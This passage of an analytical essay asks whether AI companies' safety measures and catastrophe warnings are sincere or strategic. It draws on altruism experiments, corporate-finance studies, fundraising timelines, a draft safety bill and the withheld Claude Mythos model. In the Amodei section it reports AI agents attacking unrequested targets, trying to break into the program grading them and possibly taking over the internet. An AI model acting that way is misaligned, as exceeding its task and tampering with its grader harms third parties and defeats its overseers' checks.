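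Batson concluded that altruism exists, since every known egoistic explanation had failed. That is too strong, because an argument by elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. But his experiments make it hard to believe that people help only to escape an unpleasant sight or avoid blame from others.

### Who hides from a fundraiser?

Batson's method shows that concern is present, but not how much of the conduct it explains. A team of economists tried to measure this in door-to-door fundraising. Someone who gives $5 at the door may care about the cause, or may just find it embarrassing to say no.

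DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. The fundraisers collected either for a well-regarded local children's hospital or for a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier giving the hour of the visit, and others found the same flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

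The flyer made the fundraiser easier to avoid but didn't change anything about the charity. People who wanted to give would therefore be expected to make sure they were at home, or to post a cheque if they couldn't be, while people who gave out of embarrassment would be expected to avoid the fundraiser.

Many people avoided answering the door when a flyer warned them of the visit. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by about a tenth, and the flyer with a box by about a quarter. The plain flyer had almost no effect on how many people gave, perhaps because it attracted enough keen donors to make up for the reluctant ones it warned off. But the box reduced the share who gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the hurricane centre. Nearly all of the lost donations were of $10 or less. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by post or online.

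The economists then estimated how strong each motive was. To find out how much inconvenience people would accept to avoid a visit, they also offered other households up to $10 to answer a survey and recorded how many opened the door. In their model, a donor gets satisfaction from giving, loses the money, and feels uncomfortable if she gives the fundraiser less than $10. For the hospital, the discomfort of giving nothing was worth about $3.75, or 37.5 cents for each dollar below $10. Leaving out some constants, a donor chooses a gift g of up to $10 that maximizes

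a log(10.6 + g) − g − 0.375(10 − g),

where a measures how much she cares about the hospital and log is the natural logarithm. If she can give without meeting the fundraiser, the last term disappears. Solving for the best gift gives

g = a/0.625 − 10.6 on the doorstep, and g = a − 10.6 in private,

or zero if the answer is negative.

A donor with an a of 12 would give about $1.40 in private and $8.60 on the doorstep. She cares about the hospital, but most of her doorstep gift comes from the pressure. A donor with an a of 9 also cares a little, but would give nothing in private and $3.80 on the doorstep. A person with an a of 5 would give nothing either way, though the doorstep conversation would be uncomfortable.

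DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad the fundraiser came. Each figure is a possible measure of the donors' sincerity. People who argue about a company's safety measures could make the same distinction, because a company that would do something about a danger without any private benefit might still do much less than it does now.

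Some people may like the hospital but hate talking to strangers at the door. The economists reply that these people would have posted a cheque after seeing the flyer. This is reasonable, though people who mean to post a cheque often forget, and some may enjoy giving only in person. The flyers don't seem to have made the charities look worse, since that should have reduced large donations too, and those didn't fall.

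A more serious weakness is that the hospital result depends on a statistical adjustment. In the raw data, a larger share of households gave to the hospital when they had the box (7.9%) than when they had no flyer (6.8%). Adjusting for the date and the fundraiser turns this rise into a fall. The researchers had good reason to adjust, because they hadn't run every version of the experiment in every period. But the fall is statistically significant only for the two charities together, not for the hospital alone.

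The experiment tested why people gave to a fundraiser who came to their door uninvited, so it can't show how generous they are in general. The same households may give thousands of dollars elsewhere without a fundraiser visiting.

### Does corporate virtue pay?

Economists who study corporate motives cannot run a randomized experiment on the world's companies, so they have had to wait for events that changed what companies could afford, or who paid, for reasons unrelated to how virtuous the companies were.

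Profitable companies tend to get better ratings for social responsibility. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012) argue that this is mostly because profitable companies can afford good works, rather than because good works raise profits, as many people believe. In their model, managers and shareholders care about both profit and good works. A company that is short of cash spends its money on urgent needs, such as new machinery, and starts on good works when money is easier to get. Rich companies will therefore look more virtuous even if good works earn them nothing.

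During the Internet bubble of the late 1990s, investors were suddenly willing to fund companies that had been short of money. The responsibility scores of these companies rose for a while compared with those of companies that had never been short. Hong and colleagues also found that when a company's share price rose and capital became cheaper for it, its score increased more if it had been short of money. Rusinova and Wernicke (2016), in *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, used an American tax law of 2004 as a natural experiment and likewise concluded that companies' finances affect how much they spend on responsibility.

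This weakens the argument that good works must be profitable because profitable companies do more of them, but it doesn't refute the strategic account. A company that treated good works as advertising that takes five years to pay off would also postpone them when it had no cash and resume them in a boom. Easier money changes what a company can afford to do for any motive, so the design doesn't vary one motive while holding the other constant. For the same reason, an AI company that spends more on safety after raising billions of dollars hasn't necessarily become more concerned, and one that cuts back in a lean year may be just as worried as before.

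Cheng, Hong and Shue (2023), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, came closer to separating the motives by looking at who pays for corporate giving. After the United States cut taxes on dividends in 2003, managers who owned shares in their companies kept more of each dollar of profit paid out to them, so each dollar the company gave away cost them more.

Suppose a manager would get $150,000 worth of satisfaction from a $10 million community project that earns the company nothing. She owns 2% of the shares, and before the tax cut she keeps 60 cents of each dollar of dividends, so the project costs her $120,000 and she approves it. After the tax cut she keeps 85 cents, so the project costs her $170,000 and she cancels it. A manager who owns 0.1% would approve the project both before and after the tax cut, because it would cost her less than $10,000 either way. One who owns 20%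 would reject it both times, because it would cost her more than $1 million. The tax cut should therefore matter most at companies where managers own a moderate share.

That is what the economists found. Responsibility ratings fell more at companies with moderate ownership than at the others, and these companies' valuations rose. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues also compared companies where shareholder proposals to supervise managers more closely narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. A company where such a proposal gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it gets 49%, so the comparison is almost as good as assigning the supervision at random. Closer supervision also reduced good works.

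If companies behaved responsibly only because it was profitable, managers with a larger stake in the profits should have kept it up. The study is therefore decent evidence against the strongest form of the cynical reading, at least for spending at the margin. In its summary of the study, the Society for Financial Studies allows that responsibility may be profitable on average even if managers with social preferences take it too far.

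But the result doesn't show that the managers were selfless. They may have cared about the community or enjoyed being thanked, and either motive would make them generous with other people's money. A cynic can say that the manager benefits instead of the company, but that is a different theory from saying that the company profits.

The ratings are also open to question because outsiders assign them, and a company might lose points by reporting less while doing the same amount of good. The tax cut may have affected companies in other ways too. Comparing companies with different levels of ownership accounts for this only if those other effects were similar across the groups.

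### Five questions for an AI company

These designs suggest some questions to ask about an AI company's safety measures:

- What does it do when it expects nobody outside to find out? This is the test with Janet's sealed envelopes. A measure that the company never announced, and that came to light by accident, is better evidence of concern than one it announced in a press release.
- What does it do when the payoff disappears, or arrives anyway? Suzie's tickets are the model. If a new law makes every company equally cautious, for example, a company that was cautious for an edge over its rivals has no reason to do more than the law requires.
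- How high can the price go? Cheap measures reveal little about the weight a company puts on safety, and the praise for an expensive one has to be counted as part of the payoff.
- Who pays? A founder who delays a model at the expense of her own fortune is giving stronger evidence than a hired manager who spends the shareholders' money. If executives become less cautious as their own stakes grow, their caution probably wasn't just good business.
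- What do companies with the same incentives do? Batson's students were equally free to leave, so that freedom can't explain why 91% of one group helped and only 18% of the other. If two AI companies have the same customers and face the same laws, and only one holds back a dangerous model, the shared incentives can't explain the difference.

The answers will be much less reliable than those from the experiments. There are only a few leading AI companies, and each makes few decisions in which safety and profit clearly conflict. This wouldn't matter so much if the companies differed as sharply as Batson's students. If each decision were five times as likely under one account as under the other, three independent decisions would favour that account by 125 to 1. But DellaVigna and colleagues needed thousands of households to detect a fall in giving of about two percentage points, and press reports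 about five companies won't reveal an effect that small, however many reports there are.

Nobody assigns the companies' circumstances at random, either. Batson could make it easier to leave without making the shocks any worse, but a more capable AI model is usually both worth more and more dangerous. If a company releases a weak model and withholds a strong one, it gives up more revenue than it would have by withholding the weak one, but it would also prevent more harm. Comparing companies doesn't fully solve this, since one may sell mainly to banks and another to teenagers, and they may have chosen those customers partly because of how cautious they already were.

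Batson's students thought they were taking part in a study of how people form impressions, but executives at AI companies also know that journalists and legislators are judging their motives, and that a court may one day read their emails. They can make a conspicuous sacrifice when outsiders are likely to be judging them, and save money the rest of the time. Outsiders would learn more from decisions that nobody at the company expected to be treated as a test of its motives, such as how many computers the safety team got in an ordinary month.

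## Are warnings of catastrophe a way to sell products or win favourable regulation?

Companies issue warnings to be heard, so a warning can't show how a company behaves when nobody is watching. But outsiders can check when a warning was made, who it was meant for and what its author had said and done before, which is more than they can check about most safety measures.

Critics disagree about whom the companies are trying to influence. Some say customers and investors, some say a public that might otherwise worry about the harm AI already does, and some say legislators. People often treat these charges as one, but they lead to different predictions, and any one could be true without the others.

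### Danger as advertising, distraction and capture

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he compares Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors to an imaginary glossy paper in which Ford says that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe what they say, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

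The first half of this dilemma assumes that a frightened company would quit, which contradicts the argument for staying at the frontier. The Ford comparison shows that the warnings are strange, but not what a company would gain from them, since Ford would presumably sell fewer trucks. The warnings can work as advertising only if the danger makes the product look good. In Alexander's account, the cynics reason that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business workflow.

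If warnings of catastrophe are a way to sell products, we would expect the companies with the most to gain from excitement about AI to talk most about the danger, and to do so while seeking investment. We would also expect them to emphasize how powerful their products are and say as little as possible about how badly those products behave.

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown fits that last prediction poorly. He was alarmed by the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months, and added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. A bank might pay extra for a powerful model, but not for one that ignores instructions. A cynic can fairly answer that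 the worst incident was a rival's and that Anthropic sells itself as the careful company. That would explain why Amodei wrote about OpenAI, but not why he mentioned Anthropic's own incidents.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes so that present harms look small. He considers this a better method than that of the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on training more powerful models, and none of the executives who signed observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating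 the companies' language about extinction and praising voluntary rules.

If Kayser-Bril is right, talk of extinction should make people or legislators care less about present harms, and companies should talk this way most when they face laws against those harms.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a more cautious claim. She notes that the September warnings came just as Americans were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. Whatever the executives believe, she says, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid those subjects. Her claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be correct even if every executive was terrified.

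Stoller (2026), who writes about monopolies, makes a charge similar to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, but from the other side of politics. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* says that AI executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" in the weeks before Anthropic's share offering. Stoller also doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, because they are competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models. Companies in that position could gain a lot from rules that kept competitors out.

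The charge of regulatory capture is the easiest of the three to test, because a company that asks for regulation eventually has to say which rules it wants. If the charge is true, those rules should burden the company's rivals more than the company itself.

### Who warns and who reassures

The biggest sellers of AI have mostly played down fears about it, though we would expect them to spread those fears if doing so helped sales. In June 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people in every area. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In April 2024 his successor, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about AI's astounding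 benefits and didn't mention extinction.

Nvidia is the hardest case to explain for the theory that companies warn of catastrophe to sell products. It makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and in the two years after ChatGPT's release its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Hardly any company gained more from excitement about AI, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that he had never once worried about the technology.

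At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a technology giant who said outright that AI might end humanity. The other warnings came from the leaders of specialist AI labs: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A cynic can reply that Microsoft already has customers and wants to keep them calm, while a young company with large losses has to persuade investors that it is building something that will change the world. That theory is reasonable, and it also implies that the warnings should fade as a company gets rich. Until late 2024 they did seem to be fading. But in September 2026, when Anthropic was about to list its shares at an enormous valuation, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Musk both responded favourably. The theory would need another reason for the warnings to return then, and Stoller's doubts about profitability might supply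 one.

People who play down the risks can have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that safety concerns are a ploy because they want AI to stay unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting warnings too. An executive in 2026 could serve his own interests by warning or by reassuring, so we can't predict which he will do just from the fact that he has interests.

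This comparison covers only about ten companies, and their leaders didn't end up in their jobs at random. People who expected AI to transform or destroy the world were more likely to found a company devoted to it, while the heads of retailers and social networks came to AI from other businesses. This could explain why the leaders of specialist AI companies warn more, even if none of them are using the warnings as advertising.

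### Do the warnings come when companies need money?

If warnings of danger are a form of advertising, we would expect a company to sound most frightened when it is raising money. The table lists some of the best-known statements with the deals closest to them in time.

| Date | Statement | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", mostly hopeful | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October |
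| October 2024 | Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", mostly hopeful | Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI | Anthropic raised $30 billion in February |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's report on self-improving AI | Anthropic had raised $65 billion a week earlier |
| September 2026 | Amodei's call for a slowdown | Anthropic sold shares to the public in November |
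| November 2026 | Amodei's hopeful video for investors | The same share sale |

The two 2024 essays count against the theory that warnings of catastrophe are a way to sell products or win favourable regulation, because both men were most optimistic when they needed money. The January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), fits the theory better, but in it Amodei also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way.

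A warning's closeness to a deal shows little, because Anthropic raised money so often in 2026 that most dates were shortly before a deal. Between the start of January and the end of November, 226 of the 334 days fell within the three months before one of its three deals. A warning on a random date would therefore have had about a two-thirds chance of looking suspicious. Two of the year's three warnings in the table fell within those periods, about as many as would be expected by chance.

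Comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it told investors is more useful. In his public essay in September, Amodei wrote about swarms of disobedient agents. In the video for investors, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), he said that "we can create an age of miracles" if all goes well, although he also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully. Karpf notes that the company was also promoting a potential $30 trillion market. If Anthropic thought that warnings of danger sold shares, the video would probably contain more of them than the essay.

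The comparison is imperfect because lawyers restrict what a company can say to investors around a share sale, and investors had no doubt read the newspapers in September. A cynic could say that the essay had already served as advertising, but the theory would then fit frightening essays, hopeful videos and frightening videos, and it would be harder to say what it rules out.

Anthropic's leaders had a lot of money at stake. The company priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, while existing holders sold another 23.6 million shares. Inquisitr reports that each of the seven co-founders sold nearly 3.4 million shares, which would account for everything the existing holders sold and bring each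 co-founder about $280 million.

The high price shows that two months of alarm didn't scare buyers away, but it is hard to tell whether the alarm attracted them. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which is not what an advertiser would want. That same weekend Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at that moment, which would be unusual if he was helping to stoke a panic to raise the price of AI shares.

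### Scott Alexander's case against a plot

In October 2026, Alexander called all of these stories "clearly false". He argued that AI experts without company ties are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

In a 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and some academics may hope to work for an AI company. Even so, it is hard to see how the companies could have planted this fear in so many people who don't work for them.

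Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both began warning publicly about AI in 2023. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio said he regretted his life's work. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had been working at Google and resigned to speak freely. This slip hardly weakens Alexander's argument, because someone who leaves Google to criticise AI is at least as credible as someone who never worked there.

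Other witnesses gave up more. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

Batson and Shaw warned that praise can grow with the size of a sacrifice. Coxon did get a lot of attention for resigning, with more than 110 million views of his post and a front-page story in the Wall Street Journal, according to Stoller. Some people would give up a great deal for that much attention, but dozens of engineers, most of them unknown to the public, probably would not.

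These departures are strong evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, but they do less to defend the companies' conduct. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither "is acting responsibly". That criticism deserves consideration from anyone who cites him as proof that the fear is sincere. If the most frightened employees resign, those who remain will on average be less frightened, or at least more comfortable with the work.

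Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said in September that most of his colleagues agreed with Coxon, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. A cynic could discount this because he still had a stake in the company, but anyone who thinks such warnings are advertising would still have to explain why employees chose to publicise a quarrel with a man who was calling their employer reckless.

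### What Amodei and Altman said earlier

Alexander's best evidence about Amodei is a 62-page transcript dated October 27, 2013. It records Amodei discussing strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others interested in the risks of AI. Amodei wasn't working in technology at the time. By his own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he joined the field the following year, hoping that AI would speed up medical research.

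In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he and Christiano were its entire safety team. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Sacks called the proposed agreement between companies a cartel. But Amodei had wanted something like it nine years earlier, when he had no company whose lead it could protect.

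A cynic could make more of one change in his views. He wrote in September that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to learn much from, and that it made sense now. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and by September 2026, as Karpf observes, it was winning. An agreement to slow down tends to favour whoever is ahead. But the 2023 proposal was to stop training only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so it would have given Anthropic six months to catch up. A company that merely wanted an advantage should probably have supported it.

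Altman's record is much less consistent. A few months after his warning of early 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies." In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay mentioned no specific danger except changes to the labour market. When a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if the tool decided to take over, he answered that people already live with institutions more capable than any one person. Then, in September 2026, he supported a slowdown.

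Altman may have changed his mind twice, as many researchers have, or he may have said what suited him. Fear of AI gave donors and researchers a good reason to support a nonprofit that promised to make it safe. Reassurance was more useful to a company with hundreds of millions of customers, and alarm was popular again by the autumn of 2026. Early statements show only what someone thought, or wanted others to think, when he made them. Altman's are also weaker evidence than Amodei's, because by 2015 Altman had an organisation to launch.

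### What Alexander's evidence leaves out

Alexander argues against the claim that companies invented a danger to make money, and his evidence is very good. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that companies took a real fear that already existed and used it for their own benefit. A company's leaders can be right about the danger, can have cared about it long before they had anything to sell, and can still publicise it because doing so helps their business.

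Altman's and Musk's careers could both fit this description. Musk signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI. He had been warning about AI for about a decade, so he probably meant it, but a moratorium would also have held back OpenAI while he got started.

Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is harder to assess. It does seem reckless for a cynical company that wants light regulation to tell legislators that its product might kill their voters. But so far the warnings haven't done Anthropic much harm. Its share sale went extremely well, and the federal rules that Amodei asked for in September were not in force in December.

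### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The distraction theory can be tested, and in 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three preregistered online experiments on it, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, harms it was already causing, such as bias, or its benefits.

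The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than extinction did. This result doesn't support the idea that companies can distract the public from discrimination and job losses by talking about extinction.

However, reading a few headlines isn't the same as living through three years of them. The theory is also partly about legislators, and a parliamentary committee has limited hours to divide between issues, even if a newspaper reader can worry about two at once.

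The European Union, Kayser-Bril's main example, is a fair test of this. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept rules for AI used in areas such as hiring and policing, and added duties for makers of the most capable models. European legislators seem to have responded to the talk of catastrophe by regulating both kinds of risk. The Commission did later try to weaken much of the law, as Kayser-Bril says, but the main reason it gave was Europe's need to compete.

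In the United States, Lennard suspected that warnings of doom would draw attention away from data centres. Two months later, Inquisitr reported that Texas and Georgia had elected governors who had promised to stop the construction of new ones. If the warnings were meant to distract the public, they worked badly, but that result doesn't show whether anyone intended them to.

The legislation a company drafts is a better clue to its intentions. A company that was using warnings of catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms would presumably try to get rid of those rules. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would have overridden some state laws on catastrophic risk, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

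### Who would carry the burden of Anthropic's bill?

The draft would require AI companies to let independent evaluators assess their models and practices. The evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to convince a federal court.

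If Sacks is right about regulatory capture, such a bill would be expensive for small companies. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million a year. Oreskovic puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, so the evaluation would take less than 0.02% of it. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose a tenth of it, if the law applied to companies that small.

But a company that wanted evaluations to keep out competitors would want them to be expensive, and the draft does little to raise their price. Evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". If the price fell to $200,000, the start-up would pay 0.4%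 of its revenue, which would be a poor barrier against small rivals.

Karpf makes a subtler version of the charge. He says Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, because he wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs. A rule is a smaller burden on a company that already follows it than on a large rival that doesn't. But this doesn't reveal a motive, because a sincere company would also adopt the practices it thought necessary and then want everyone else to follow them.

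The draft looks much more like an attempt to protect the company from the government. Hashim points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, and would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states couldn't suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. So developers would pay most of the direct expense, which might be small, but the government would have to prove its case, and the public would be at risk if it failed to do so in time.

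That is still self-interest, but not the kind Sacks described. He accused Anthropic of wanting harsh rules that would crush its competitors, while the safety advocates accuse it of wanting weak rules that would also benefit its competitors. The draft is evidence for the advocates' theory and against Sacks's. A reader who accepts both accusations can call Anthropic self-interested whatever rules it supports.

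Hashim also suggests that Anthropic may have acted out of fear of the government, rather than greed or concern for safety. The Trump administration had already singled the company out, so it might reasonably fear giving officials the power to shut down its models. That fear would explain the draft's demanding court procedure. It explains less well why the draft also overrides state laws such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported when few others would. Amodei said in his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

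Hashim thinks the draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, in its rules on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's answers to the criticism have been inconsistent. A spokesperson first told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. In December Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

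All of this could be true if a policy team turned a framework that its chief executive had approved into legal language that he wouldn't have approved. In that case, the draft is better evidence about the people who wrote it, and how closely Amodei was watching them, than about his own wishes. His November essay proposed principles for a stricter law that would let the government block risky training. The next text Anthropic gives Congress will show which of these documents the company was prepared to act on.

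### A sincere fear can still serve a company

The early statements, the survey and the resignations mostly concern what people believe. In terms of the mixed account, Alexander gives evidence that the people who run these companies think H, the harm a company expects to prevent, is large, but very little evidence about w, the weight they give to safety.

It also doesn't show what a frightened company will do. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to Alexander's defence of careful companies that race ahead to build a lead for safety research. Buterin compares this approach with a brash plan for American dominance in AI. He finds the approach wise and well meant and the plan domineering, but says that in practice they "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the good people have to hurry because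 AI is dangerous.

Sincere fear also makes some of a company's decisions harder to excuse. Suppose a company opposes a law that would cost it $1 billion. If its leaders think AI is harmless, we can't infer from their opposition how much they care about other people's safety. If they think the law would prevent $100 billion of harm, they value preventing a dollar of that harm at no more than a cent of the company's money.

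This is roughly Hashim's complaint about the draft bill, which could never adapt to new dangers. He notes that Jack Clark had recently said AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. If Clark was exaggerating to attract customers, the bill was ordinary lobbying. But he seems much more likely to have meant it, and in that case Anthropic has to explain why it circulated the bill a month before it sold its shares.

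## What do the companies' decisions and private records show?

Nobody wrote down in advance what a sincere or a strategic AI company would do in 2026, so anyone testing the two accounts against that year has to work out the predictions in hindsight. It is easy to fit such predictions to the known outcomes without meaning to, so they deserve less credit than real forecasts. Most of the well-documented decisions are Anthropic's, because it talks the most about safety and reporters hold it to what it says.

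### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave access to organisations whose software many others rely on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they would have time to fix flaws in that software before criminals got similar tools. Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters that send risky requests to a weaker model.

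OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the Mythos launch as the same tactic. The fear about GPT-2 looks overblown now, but it could still have been sincere. According to Alexander, Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2, was at that time "constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release".

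People have proposed four explanations for the Mythos decision. Anthropic may have feared what hackers would do with the model, wanted publicity, lacked the computers to serve it, or worried that rivals would copy it by training their own models on its answers (distillation).

Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, which is evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger for publicity. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.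 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so the test didn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed an attack on a second network, which the first version had failed to do.

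Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model on its own code and fixed 271 security flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that an earlier Claude model had found 22. Sceptics pointed out that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three numbered vulnerabilities (Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026)), though browser makers often bundle many bugs under one number. Mozilla also said that a person with enough time could have found all 271 flaws. So the danger, still serious, was that the model made skilled hacking quick and cheap.

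These results show that the company didn't invent the danger, but it may still have been glad of the publicity. A loud announcement doesn't show whether it was, because a company that wanted to warn the world's programmers would also have made a loud announcement.

The shortage of computers is a much better rival explanation. In March, before the launch, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 files in a public data store, including a draft of the announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft gave cyberattacks as the reason for a slow release. But Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release" (The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). The company's products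 were already becoming less reliable because it had too few servers for its customers (The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*). Adepu reported in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its investors the delay was due to limited computing power. OpenAI was not a neutral observer, but Anthropic's own draft partly supports its claim.

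Either the model's danger or its cost might have been enough on its own for Anthropic to hold it back in April. The decision is therefore very weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have withheld a model it could afford to sell.

These obstacles shrank together, so the timing doesn't help separate them. When Fable came out in June, it had new safeguards and cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. But computing capacity was still scarce enough that Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately.

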